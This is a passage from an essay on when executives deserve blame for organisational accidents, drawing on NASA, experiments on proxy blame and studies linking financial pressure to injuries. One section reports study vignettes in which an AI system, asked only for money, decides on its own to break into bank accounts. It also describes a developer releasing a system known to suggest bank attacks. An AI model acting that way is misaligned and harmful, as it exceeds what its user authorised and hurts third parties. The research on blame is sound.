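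Perrow thinks investigators too often blame a poor safety culture instead. He points out that the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster did this, that NASA's response did not prevent the loss of the *Columbia*, and that the second inquiry blamed the culture again. He suspects that efforts to improve safety culture fail because an effective one would threaten the interests of the people at the top. That is possible, but he also says that cultures are very resistant to change, which would explain the repetition even if NASA's leaders had tried hard.

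He admitted that executive failure is difficult to prove, because a bad result could also come from a mistaken strategy or a poorly run organization. He thought the necessary evidence was likely to come out only when someone took executives to court. The cases that reach court therefore cannot show how common executive failure is. He thought that officials in the George W. Bush administration had failed in this way when they dismissed warnings about terrorism before September 2001, but conceded that he could not prove it and that the Clinton administration might have done just as badly. The comparison with the Clinton administration is a kind of substitution test, and it leaves his charge unsettled.

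The financial crisis of 2008 shows that honest observers can disagree widely about what executives knew. *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (2010) describes the crisis as a "normal accident" made possible by a series of political, regulatory and organizational decisions. Perrow coined that term for accidents that nobody can reliably prevent because a system's parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads quickly between them. But in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he refused to apply it to the crisis, arguing that key people knew how great the risks were and that complexity only made deception easier and the consequences wider.

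Perrow also rejected the explanation that financiers were victims of beliefs shared by everyone around them. He thought they had shaped those beliefs for personal gain. He called his evidence for this anecdotal, and plentiful warnings do not show that each banker believed them. But if he was right, the bankers cannot excuse themselves by saying that everyone was doing it, because they had helped to bring that about.

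Perrow had more hope of preventing disasters through regulation, followed by lawsuits when companies break the rules, than through blaming or replacing executives. He thought it extremely difficult for companies to replace executives who fail, because the chief executive's allies tend to fill the board that appoints him. He also wanted hazardous organizations to be smaller so that each failure would do less harm. In a 2011 article, he added that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist, because no amount of effort will make them safe. The decision to build such a system may need more scrutiny than any other.

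### Executives who lack control

Executives may have less control than an organization chart suggests. They can order a cut in a day, but it may take them years to change how people on a night shift treat an alarm. They also face pressure from outside. Dulac and colleagues describe how other parts of the US government pressed NASA to justify its shuttle spending, and how more flights brought in more money but left less time for maintenance and testing.

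NASA's managers could not remove that pressure, but they could decide how much of it to pass on. Before the *Columbia* accident, shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down to a launch that would effectively complete the International Space Station. Dulac and colleagues say this signaled to staff that the schedule mattered more than other goals, whatever managers claimed about safety. Managers could easily have left the screensaver out. It would be unfair to blame executives for all of NASA's budget troubles, but reasonable to ask them about the screensaver.

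The same reasoning applies to the ten plants. Suppose a bank had threatened to withdraw its loans unless the company saved $2 million a year. The chief executive would have had to cut something, just as the plant manager did. He could still have protected the valve tests, given up his own bonus or closed the least profitable plant. The bank's threat would excuse a great deal if he had considered these options and had good reasons to reject them, but much less if he had not considered them.

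### Ignorance, innocent and arranged

An executive who did not know about a danger usually has a better defence than one who did, and in a large organization ignorance is often innocent. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes how blind spots, denial of risk and structural obstacles can keep people from recognizing warnings or acting on them while a disaster builds up. A large number of known problems can have a similar effect. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle flew with over 3,000 waivers at any time, each of which allowed it to fly with a potential problem that was not completely resolved. A manager could know they all existed without being able to tell which one mattered.

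Distance can also leave executives ignorant of the work. *High reliability organizations* (2019) treats very hands-off top management as an organizational failure, and suggests Boeing's decision to move its headquarters to Chicago, far from its engineers and factories in Seattle, as an example. Companies move headquarters for many reasons, and the resulting ignorance may be unintended. But an executive who moves away from the work then has a reason to set up another way of hearing about it.

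Executives sometimes arrange their own ignorance. Suppose the chief executive of the ten plants used to receive a monthly list of overdue valve tests. Two years before the explosion, he told his staff to stop sending it because it "only caused trouble". After the explosion, he truthfully says he did not know about the twenty untested valves. But he should be judged for the earlier decision that left him ignorant, which he made with plenty of time and a fair idea of what he would be missing.

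Investigators can look for signs that an executive avoided learning about safety problems. They can compare the information he received about safety with what he received about money. If he saw every plant's costs each Monday but never saw the overdue tests, he evidently knew how to get information when he wanted it. They can also ask who stopped a report, what reason that person gave at the time, and what happened to the last manager who brought the executive bad news.

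None of this is conclusive. He might have cancelled the list because it ran to 90 pages and made the important items hard to find, which would be sensible if he had asked for a shorter one. An executive who merely failed to ask is less to blame than one who stopped the reports, but he still had a duty to know roughly how dangerous his plants were, and with six months to prepare a budget he had time to find out.

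### Studying every level without blame

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, takes a third position. She wants investigators to examine executives as thoroughly as operators, but not in order to blame either. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) discusses her STAMP model, which explains accidents as failures of control. A controller can be a regulator, a board, a plant manager, an operator or a piece of software. Each tries to keep something within safe limits and relies on feedback to know whether it is succeeding. Investigators work out what each controller was supposed to do, what it did, and why that seemed right given the feedback it had.

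At the ten plants, the investigators would find that the chief executive controlled maintenance through budgets, and that the only feedback he received was weekly costs and a yearly count of injuries. Neither figure would change when technicians stopped testing valves. An obvious remedy is to send him the number of overdue tests and require his approval before it rises above a set limit. The investigators can recommend this without deciding whether he is a bad man, and he may be more willing to help them if they don't judge him.

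Hopkins considers Leveson's approach very similar to Reason's, despite her harsh criticism of him, and both do examine decisions made far from the accident. Unlike a search for culprits, Leveson's approach lets people fix the feedback without first passing moral judgement. But if the chief executive cancelled the monthly list because he did not want to know, he may find a way to ignore the new figure too. His motive would then affect whether the remedy will work, as well as how much he is to blame.

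Investigators may fail to look beyond operators even when nobody is blamed. *Managing Without Blame* (Lupton and Warren, 2016) cites Jerry Busby's study of the rail industry, in which train drivers readily accepted that they had made errors because nobody would blame them. As a result, investigators had less reason to look for failures in the wider system. Leveson's method guards against this by requiring an account of every controller, including those at the top.

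In *Beyond the limitations of safety systems*, Reason calls a "no blame" culture "neither desirable nor workable". He says that where an organization draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters less than whether everyone in it accepts the line. Staff are unlikely to accept a line that is never applied to their chief executive.

### When blame is deserved

Whether an executive deserves blame depends partly on what blame is for. Lupton and Warren describe a utilitarian view on which blame is a mild punishment that people use to improve each other's behaviour. On this view, it makes sense to blame people only for what they choose, or at least for what they can control. Blaming the technician would then be pointless, since no amount of blame will let him test 30 valves in 20 hours. Blaming the chief executive also seems pointless on this view if his bonus would lead any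 successor to make the same cut, unless the blame frightens boards into changing the bonuses.

But people also blame those whose behaviour they can no longer change, such as historical figures and retired managers. If only results mattered, it could be right to blame someone severely for a small lapse and ignore a much worse act whenever that had better effects. The philosopher Bernard Williams added that blame changes people's behaviour only if they accept it as justified, so its usefulness cannot be its only justification.

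T. M. Scanlon sees blame as a response to a damaged relationship, such as trusting a friend less after a betrayal. Critics object that people often blame strangers, with whom they had no relationship to damage. This objection seems weaker for executives, because someone who runs a chemical plant has obligations to its workers and neighbours even if he has never met them. Angela Smith instead sees blame as a protest that someone has broken a standard. On her view, people can sensibly blame an executive for doing what all his peers would have done, because they may be protesting the whole practice.

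On Scanlon's and Smith's views, an executive can deserve blame even if blaming him will prevent nothing. I think he deserves it if he could have decided otherwise without sacrificing more than people could fairly ask of him, if he knew of the danger or should have found out, and if he fell short of a standard that came with his post. The same conditions apply to operators, though executives will meet them more often. The executive whose staff hid the untested valves from him despite his questions does not meet them.

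Other philosophers think blame necessarily involves a feeling, such as anger, and people naturally feel angrier after five deaths than after an uneventful year. But the chief executive gave the same order to ten plants, and only one of them exploded. If he deserves blame for ordering the cut, he already deserved it when he signed the order, before any plant exploded, though hardly anyone would have thought of blaming him then.

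## Experiments on how people blame leaders

In real cases it is hard to tell whether people blame an executive for what he did or for his position, because he usually held the position when he did it. Some people might have blamed the chief executive of the ten plants even if he had taken the job a week after the explosion. Experimenters can separate these two reasons for blame by inventing a leader who could not have contributed to an accident and asking people how responsible he is.

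### Leaders who arrived after the accident

*Blaming leaders for organizational accidents* (Zemba, Young and Morris, 2006) reports three studies of how people blame leaders. In the first, about 325 residents of Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, answered a mailed questionnaire about a shipping company's driver who hit someone while speeding. The company strictly prohibited speeding, but the driver often sped. His supervisor retired just after the accident and was replaced. In one version, the driver was working at the time. In two others, it was a holiday and he was using his own vehicle to help either a friend or his supervisor move.

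Respondents rated how responsible everyone was, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (fully). When the driver had been working, the company averaged 3.52 and the new supervisor 2.06. When he had been helping a friend, the company averaged 1.78 and the new supervisor 1.50. The new supervisor had played no part in any version, yet his rating rose with the company's. Once the researchers accounted for how responsible each respondent thought the company was, whether the driver had been at work made no further difference to the new supervisor's rating. They concluded that people had blamed the company first and then extended some of that blame to the person now in charge. This is proxy blame, in which people blame a leader as the organization's representative, whatever the leader personally did.

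Respondents who rated the new supervisor as more responsible also tended to want him to apologize and to lose money through a pay cut or a fine. They were no more likely than others to want him to improve training or monitoring. This suggests they did not mean only that he should now sort things out, which would be role responsibility.

The second study used a cleaner story and compared 56 students at Stanford with 60 at Gakushuin University in Japan. A school cook forgot to refrigerate some eggs, and a pupil got food poisoning. In one version the principal had run the school for five years, and in the other he joined only after the poisoning. To make sure that students had understood this, the researchers asked whether the new principal could have prevented it, and excluded two Americans who thought he could. The remaining students gave these average ratings, again out of 4, in the version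 with the new principal:

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Cook responsible | 3.94 | 3.87 |
| School responsible | 2.94 | 3.84 |
| Former principal responsible | 2.32 | 3.13 |
| New principal responsible | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| New principal should take a pay cut | 1.03 | 1.84 |

The Japanese students blamed the school more readily, which accounted for part of the difference in how the two groups rated the new principal. Students who blamed the school passed more of that blame on to the new principal if they thought he was in a position to represent the school. How much control they thought he had over the poisoning made no significant difference.

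In the third study, 81 American and 81 Japanese students read about two factories on a lake whose harmless wastes mixed and produced a poison that nobody could have predicted. Depending on the version, the factories had always belonged to one company, belonged to two separate companies, or belonged to two companies that merged after the harm occurred but before anyone discovered it. The same chief executives had been in charge throughout. Japanese students held the merged company's executives about as responsible (8.41 out of 10) as those who had always run one company (8.22), and much more responsible than those who ran separate companies (6.93), even though the merged company's factories had been run separately when the harm occurred. Americans rated the merged company's executives at 4.96, no higher than those of separate companies (5.93) and lower than those of a single company (7.22).

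### How much of the blame is proxy blame?

Proxy blame in these studies is fairly weak. On the scale used for the school, 2 meant "not much" and 3 meant "somewhat so". The average Japanese student thought the new principal was not much to blame, and the average American barely blamed him. Students in both countries blamed the cook most. They also gave a principal who had been there for five years blame ratings of 2.17 in the United States and 3.00 in Japan, almost a full point higher than the newcomer's. Even in Japan, then, students mostly blamed people for what they had done or could have prevented.

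The principal of five years is a harder case than the newcomer. The story mentioned nothing he had done wrong, so students who blamed him may have assumed that a good principal would have had a rule about eggs. That could be a fair inference about his duties or just another way of blaming him for his position. The same doubt applies to the American students who read the lake story and gave executives about 5 to 7 points of blame out of 10 for a poison that the best science of the time could not have predicted. Those ratings look too high if the students meant culpability, but not if they meant that executives should answer for what their factories release.

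The researchers wrote the story so that the new principal was innocent. They can therefore show that people sometimes blame a leader more than his conduct justifies, but not that this happened in any particular real case. A real chief executive may be a convenient symbol of the company and also have cut the maintenance budget against advice. If people would have blamed anyone in his position, their anger is poor evidence against him, and someone still has to examine his budget decisions to find out whether he deserved it.

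### When a leader apologizes for an organization

In 1985 a Japan Airlines jet flew into a mountain, killing 520 people. The airline's president, Yasumoto Takagi, apologized on television, bowed, resigned, and travelled the country to apologize to the victims' families. Zemba and colleagues note that nobody had yet identified the cause. They also mention a Japanese health minister who apologized and took a 20% pay cut over blood products contaminated with HIV, although he had joined the ministry long after the harm was done.

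These leaders may have done something useful by apologizing. A company can't bow to a grieving family, so its president does it on the company's behalf, which shows that the company takes the deaths seriously. Michael Morris, one of the three researchers, explains in Columbia Business School's *The Blame Game* (2007) that the Japanese public may see a leader who refuses to apologize as shirking a moral duty, while Americans are more likely to take an apology as an admission that the leader caused the accident. The researchers suspected that such apologies restore trust, but left it to others to test this.

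An apology of this kind lets leaders be accountable even if they are not culpable, and they can reasonably accept it as part of the job. It can do harm if the resignation satisfies people before anyone knows why the aircraft crashed. Sanders had a similar fear about finding a guilty party. Punishment is harder to justify than an apology. If a court convicted a port's chief executive as a proxy for his company, as has been claimed, it punished him for what he represented and not for his own culpability.

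### Rank and the romance of leadership

People might also blame leaders because they overestimate how much leaders control. In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich argued that people romanticize leaders as the force behind whatever happens to an organization. In their experiments, people read short accounts of a company's results and judged how far the leader explained them. They gave the leader more weight when the results were extremely good or extremely bad.

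The romantic view of leaders differs from proxy blame because it includes the belief that the leader caused the outcome. The Japanese students could blame a new principal even though they knew the principal had not caused it. The romantic view is a particular problem after accidents like the crash of flight 261, where the number of deaths is a poor guide to how much any one decision contributed.

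Gibson and Schroeder (2003), in *Who Ought to Be Blamed?*, varied a person's place in the hierarchy and found that leaders attracted more blame than people in lower positions but no more credit. If people simply exaggerated leaders' control, they should also have given leaders extra credit for success. People in senior positions tended to get more blame than credit, while the reverse was true for people in junior positions. Participants were also less likely to blame groups than individuals, which gives a board some reason to let its chief executive take the blame alone.

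One explanation is that people expect more of leaders, so they see success as what the company pays leaders for. This expectation is not necessarily a bias, because a participant who knows only someone's rank may reasonably assume that a senior person could have done more. The experiment shows that rank affects blame, but it does not show how much of the effect would remain if participants knew exactly what the leader could have done.

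### Harm that a leader foresaw

Some leaders know that their decisions will do harm. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers. The second version replaces "harm" with "help".

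Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally, although he had been just as indifferent. Knobe then asked 42 people about a lieutenant who orders soldiers up a hill without caring what happens to them. When the order sent them into enemy fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of enemy fire, 30% said he had done that intentionally. Across both experiments, the average blame for harm was 4.8 out of 6, and the average praise for help was 1.4.

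Other researchers have mostly confirmed the result. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successful replications from 2018. One of them, in *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), found a somewhat larger effect than the original (a standardized difference of 1.75 against 1.45). However, Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students who read sixteen different stories. The effect may therefore depend on the story or the culture.

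The chairman is at fault because he knew about the harm and did not care, and most people would say he deserves blame whatever they think about his intentions. It's also reasonable to give him little praise for a benefit he did not care about. In an inquiry, though, people who are already angry with an executive may describe a harm he accepted as one he wanted, and treat him as a worse man than he is. Investigators can guard against this by recording what he knew separately from what he was trying to do.

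Knobe's chairman was also told that the harm would happen. Executives more often learn only that it might, as the chief executive of the ten plants did when he read the estimate of 1 in 200. Calling the explosion intentional would be much harder to justify in his case, and these experiments do not show whether people would do so.

### Judging a precaution after the flood

When an executive accepts a risk, people usually judge after the accident whether a precaution was worth its cost. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski studied such judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a bridge. Others heard that the city had decided against the precaution and that a flood had followed, then decided whether the city had been negligent.

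About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. More than half of the second group thought the city had been negligent to reach the same conclusion. That group also gave higher estimates of the flood's likelihood. Warning some participants about hindsight did not significantly reduce the effect.

A flood is some evidence that floods were more likely than the city believed, so participants had a reason to raise their estimates a little. But negligence depends on what the city could have known when it decided, and one flood can't justify so large a change in the verdict. The result applies directly to executives, who turn down many precautions in every budget. To run a version of the substitution test without hindsight, an inquiry could copy the first half of the experiment by giving experienced managers the file without the outcome and asking which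 precautions they would have paid for.

### Harm done by AI systems

When an AI system causes harm, people can blame its user, the company behind it or the system itself. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, also asked about the technology company's executives. They compared drivers and soldiers with people who had left the same tasks to autonomous vehicles or robots. Participants put less blame on the people who had handed over the task. When humans were less involved in the harm, or knew less about the programming that led to it, participants put more of the blame on manufacturers and executives.

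That pattern could reflect people's conduct as well as their position, since the machine's makers had more influence over what it did. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants more information about the developer's conduct. In one story, a malicious user tells an AI system to make money by breaking into bank accounts. The developer had found in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the user's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI system's at 49. They thought the developer had been better able than the user to foresee the harm (81 against 71).

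In another story, the user asks only for money and the AI system decides on its own to rob banks. This time the developer had failed to test it properly. Participants blamed the developer about as much as before, so they did not seem to treat ignorance as much of an excuse when the developer should have run the tests. The comparison is rough, though, because the user's instructions also differed between the stories. Telling participants about the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI system.

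Blame can also move towards people with less power. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among a victim, a user, the company that deployed an AI system and the system itself. About 36% of them gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the system 15%, then gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%.

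In 73% of the cases in which jurors had blamed the system, some of its share of the blame shifted to the victim or the user. Much of this was rescaling, since the other parties' percentages have to grow when one party drops out. The victim or user gained more than rescaling would explain in 27% of cases, and most jurors had never blamed the system. Still, a company that blames an AI might benefit even if the court rejects that excuse.

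Employees who work with AI may have a similar problem. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants read about a bank employee who handled loans with a partner, and about a harmful mistake that either could have made. Participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI system than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. They did this even when they imagined being the employee. The researchers' explanation is that people see AI as having less freedom to act, so they expect the human to have stepped in. The participants had no executive to consider, though in a real bank an executive might have set a daily number of loans that left the employee no time to check the system's work.

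Participants in the three 2026 experiments answered questions about companies, users and employees, but none about a chief executive separately, so the results can't show whether people would blame the head of an AI company as its proxy. Researchers could test this by adapting the school principal story so that a chief executive joins an AI company after it has released a harmful model.

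## Statistical studies of leaders, financial pressure and learning after failure

Participants in experiments sometimes blame a leader who could not have affected the outcome. Real chief executives may affect outcomes a great deal, and researchers have tried for over fifty years to measure how much. They have mostly measured profit, which companies report every year, and very rarely safety. Other researchers have matched companies' accounts with injury records to see whether workers get hurt more often when their employer is short of money.

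### Dividing up profit

Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this research in 1972 with a study of 13 industries over 20 years. They and their successors measure the variance in profits, or how much profits differ between companies and from year to year. They first calculate how much of it they can predict from the calendar year alone, since a recession hurts nearly everyone. Then they add the industry, the company, and finally the chief executive at the time. They call the improvement from this last step the chief-executive effect. It is large if companies do consistently better or worse under particular executives than their year, industry and own history would suggest.

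Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades*, cite a typical result for American companies. The year accounted for 4% of the variance in profit, the industry for 12%, the company for 19% and the chief executive for 13%, which left 52% unexplained. Most estimates of the chief-executive effect are near 15%, but they vary with the period and the method. In their own data on 1,015 companies, the effect on profit per dollar of sales rose from 4% in 1950–1969 to 16% in 1990–2009. Another standard method gave 9% and 26% for the same data. They also cite earlier research that found a far larger effect in American companies than in Japanese ones, although Zemba and colleagues found proxy blame to be stronger in Japan.

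### Luck that looks like leadership

Some of the chief-executive effect is an illusion, as an invented example shows. A company has two chief executives, who serve for two years each and make no difference at all. A coin toss decides each year's profit: $6 million for heads, $2 million for tails. There are 16 possible sequences. In two of them profit never changes, so there is nothing to explain. The other 14 are equally likely:

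| Profits over the four years | Number of sequences | Apparent chief-executive effect |
|---|---|---|
| One executive has both good years, the other both bad years | 2 | 100% |
| Three years are alike and one differs | 8 | 33% |
| Each executive has one good year and one bad year | 4 | 0% |

For example, if the profits are 6, 6, 6 and 2, their average is 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 12. The first executive's average is 6 and the second's is 4. If we predict each year's profit using the average for that year's executive, the squared errors add up to 8, so the executives seem to explain 4 of the 12, or 33%. Across all 14 sequences, the executives seem to explain a third of the variance on average, even though they had no effect on profits.

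In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014), Markus Fitza showed that this happens with real companies too. He kept the real companies, industries and chief executives but replaced the profits with random numbers. The chief executives seemed to explain 13.3% of the variance in them, compared with 17.7% in the real profits. He concluded that only about 4 or 5 percentage points of the effect could clearly be distinguished from chance.

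In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) objected that Fitza had left out a standard correction for the number of executives in the analysis. With the correction, the CEO effect was 13% in real profits and zero in random ones. The same correction lowers the average in the coin example from a third to zero.

But the correction works only if each year's luck is independent of the last, and companies often have several good or bad years in a row for reasons unrelated to their leaders. Suppose that in the coin example each year has a three-in-four chance of repeating the previous year's result. The two executives, who have no effect, then seem to explain 46% of the variance on average, and 19% after the correction. In *How much do CEOs really matter*, Fitza (2017) replied to his critics that under more realistic assumptions about chance,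 the effect of chief executives almost disappears whichever method researchers use.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, allowed for such runs of luck by shuffling the order in which each company's chief executives had served, while keeping the length of each one's term. If the real order explains profits no better than the shuffled orders do, there is no sign that it mattered who was in charge. Across nearly 600 large American companies, the real chief executives seemed to explain 13.6% of the variation in return on assets, and the shuffled ones 14.7%.

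Of the nine financial outcomes that Berry and Fowler tested, only cash holdings showed a statistically significant effect. Nine independent tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. But overhead spending, which can include training, narrowly missed significance, so it would be rash to conclude that chief executives make no difference to how companies spend money.

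Berry and Fowler also assumed that leaders affect results only in the years they serve, which is a serious limitation for studying safety. If an executive cuts maintenance and leaves, and a valve fails three years later, this test would attribute the failure to the successor.

### What a small effect would mean

Even a perfectly measured chief-executive effect would show only how much executives differ from one another. If every available candidate would have ordered the 10% maintenance cut at the ten chemical plants, the chief-executive effect on explosions would be zero, even though the cut made an explosion five times as likely. A small effect, like the substitution test, therefore suggests that a replacement would have done much the same, but the decision could still have been harmful.

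Some researchers avoid part of this problem by studying what happens when a company unexpectedly loses its chief executive. *Do CEOs Matter* (2020) found that chief executives' hospital stays had a significant effect on profitability and investment. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023) studied chief executives who died in office. Many of the deaths caused large changes in the share price, which predicted later changes in the company's operating performance. Investors welcomed some of the deaths, apparently because they thought the executive was overpaid or wrong for the job.

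*CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) covers all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022. It compares real changes of chief executive with made-up ones at firms where the same person stayed in charge. A better chief executive raised a firm's performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%. The study assumes that owners make the strategic decisions and chief executives make only operational ones, so its estimate applies to a fairly narrow job.

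Chief executives therefore probably do affect their companies, but the often-quoted figure of 15% is a poor guide to how much. None of these estimates measures an executive's effect on accidents. An executive who raised profits by cutting maintenance could look like a good leader in every one of these studies until the cuts caused an accident.

### Chief executives and injuries

A few researchers have compared chief executives by how many of their workers get hurt. Canadian researchers surveyed 2,714 frontline workers, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers in 54 organizations. According to OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries*, they found that chief executives affect injuries largely through other people, such as supervisors, as one would expect of someone who rarely visits the shop floor. A chief executive's influence therefore depends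 partly on whether supervisors cooperate.

Companies had almost 24% fewer injuries if their chief executive had lived through a natural disaster as a child, according to a study led by researchers at Concordia University in Montreal (Education News Canada, 2026). The researchers looked up where more than 500 heads of large American companies had lived between the ages of five and fifteen, and whether natural disasters had struck those counties during those years. The difference remained after they allowed for company size, industry, financial pressure and union strength.

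The study rules out reverse causation, since injuries in 2005 cannot have caused a hurricane in 1955. But a company that already cares about safety might prefer to hire a cautious chief executive. Other researchers have linked injuries to overconfidence and to pay in shares, according to Claims Journal (2026). If researchers test enough traits against injury records, some will match by chance. The 24% figure may well shrink when somebody repeats the study with other data.

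### Meeting the forecast

The evidence that money affects safety is better. A company's share price can fall sharply if it earns slightly less than analysts predicted. eBay's fell by 22% in early 2005 after it missed a forecast by one cent per share. Managers who fear such a fall can make people work faster, or postpone spending on things like training, to bring profit up to the forecast.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for the effects of this pressure in injury records from 2002 to 2011. They had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), which reprints an article by the two researchers. They could not observe pressure directly, so they singled out companies that had met the forecast exactly or narrowly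 beaten it. Earlier research had shown that such companies are more likely than others to have adjusted their earnings to do so.

About one worker in 24 was injured in a year at companies that only just met their forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at the others, a difference of roughly 12%. Injuries were less common both at companies that missed their forecasts and at those that beat them comfortably, so poor performance alone doesn't explain the difference. Among the companies that only just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where output per employee had risen and where discretionary spending had fallen. Some companies probably strained to meet the forecast and missed it anyway, so the comparison may understate the effect of the pressure.

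The data cannot fully rule out an innocent explanation. An unexpectedly busy year could push a company's profit just over the forecast and also tire its workers, even if no manager had thought about the forecast. A busy year would not explain the link with spending cuts as easily.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety*, however, found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety in calls with investors. The danger seems to come from having a target just within reach rather than from analysts' attention.

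### Debt, cash and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied whether workers get hurt more often when their company is short of money. They used records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. For their main results, they compared each workplace with itself in other years. Otherwise, debt could appear to cause injuries just because some dangerous workplaces, such as foundries, tend to borrow a lot.

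When a company's debt rose by 22 cents for every dollar of its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% in the following year. The average workplace in the sample had 353 employees and would have about 15 injuries a year at the average rate, so the increase amounts to slightly less than one extra injury a year. Injuries serious enough to keep somebody off work rose by 6.5%. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which suggests that the injuries weren't causing the debt. But Cohn and Wardlaw warn that this isn't strong evidence that debt causes injuries, since something else might have changed at the same time as the debt.

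They therefore looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the US government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Workplaces whose parent companies had such profits became safer than similar workplaces whose parents had none.
- In 2008 banks were reluctant to lend, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt to repay that year. Their injury rates rose compared with those of other companies.
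- When oil prices went up, oil companies had more cash. Injury rates fell at the workplaces they owned outside the oil business.

For each experiment, Cohn and Wardlaw estimated how much injuries would respond to the same size of change in cash flow, and got 8.7%, 11.9% and 8.4%. The experiments have weaknesses. The companies with debts to repay in 2008 already had a different trend in injuries before the crisis, and the oil experiment involved only 19 companies. But the three experiments affected mostly different companies, so unrelated errors are unlikely to have pushed all three estimates in the same direction.

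These studies count ordinary injuries, such as sprains and cuts, and a company that prevents falls well may still be careless about explosions. But Cohn and Wardlaw cite studies of deadlier accidents that found similar patterns. Airlines with lower operating margins were more likely to have serious accidents, and Chinese coal mines had more deaths when their companies had more debt. They also cite a small study that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though it counted violations, not injuries.

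### Did executives choose this, or did the pressure?

The oil experiment shows most clearly that decisions about money can affect safety on the shop floor. A higher oil price does not by itself make a chemical plant safer. Somebody at head office had to give the plant more of the money or stop asking it for savings. Cohn and Wardlaw make the same point more generally, that company budgets and policies drive the safety measures workplaces carry out.

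But executives did not set the price of oil or cause the banking crisis, and sometimes outsiders demand the cuts. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) studied companies that had broken the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say in how a company is run. Injuries rose after the lenders intervened, which the study attributes to pressure to cut costs. An inquiry that looked only at the chief executive of such a company would miss the lenders' role.

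Managers under financial pressure still have some choice, since companies facing similar pressure from investors did not all respond in the same way. Caskey and Ozel found that narrowly meeting a forecast had less effect on injuries when injuries were more costly or more visible to managers. The effect was smaller in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record.

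In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers and workers lose sight of safety because a forecast is close and definite while an injury seems unlikely. They do not describe these managers as amoral calculators. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000 in market value, although they warn readers to treat the figure with caution. If it is even roughly right, some of the savings also left shareholders worse off, which looks more like inattention than greed.

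These figures are averages over hundreds or thousands of companies. They make it more plausible that a particular budget cut contributed to a particular accident, but they cannot show that it did. They also suggest that the typical executive under pressure lets safety slip a little, which makes it harder to single out one executive for blame fairly. Investigators would need to know whether that executive's workplaces became more dangerous than those of other companies under the same financial pressure.

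### Learning from surgical deaths

Dekker and Sanders both feared that people who have found a culprit will stop looking for other causes. Desai (2015), in *Learning Through the Distribution of Failures Within an Organization*, tested a version of this idea using records of heart bypass operations at more than 115 hospitals in California. At some hospitals, a few surgeons had performed most of the operations after which patients died, while at others the deaths were spread over many surgeons.

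Hospitals improved most when the deaths had been spread across many surgeons. Fortune describes one hospital where half the surgeons had lost at least one bypass patient within two years. It introduced new treatment protocols, trained its staff and set up multidisciplinary committees to look for problems, and no bypass patient died the next year. When a few surgeons accounted for the deaths, they tended to leave, but death rates did not fall afterwards. Vinit Desai argues that leaders who see failures concentrated in a few people investigate less thoroughly and "merely dismiss culpable parties", whether or not those people were the cause.

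The year without deaths is weak evidence on its own. A hospital that performs 100 operations a year, each with a 2% risk of death, will have no deaths in about 13% of years even if it never improves. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied the usual statistical method for studies of this kind to simulated data in which nobody learned anything, and the method still found strong signs of learning. Using improved methods on liver transplant data, the paper found no direct evidence that failures had led to learning.

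The two groups of hospitals may also have had different problems. Deaths spread across many surgeons are more likely to have a common cause, such as poor care after operations, that a hospital can fix with a new protocol. Deaths under one surgeon may reflect that surgeon's skill, or a habit of accepting the sickest patients. So hospitals where deaths were spread across many surgeons might have improved more even if every hospital had investigated equally well.

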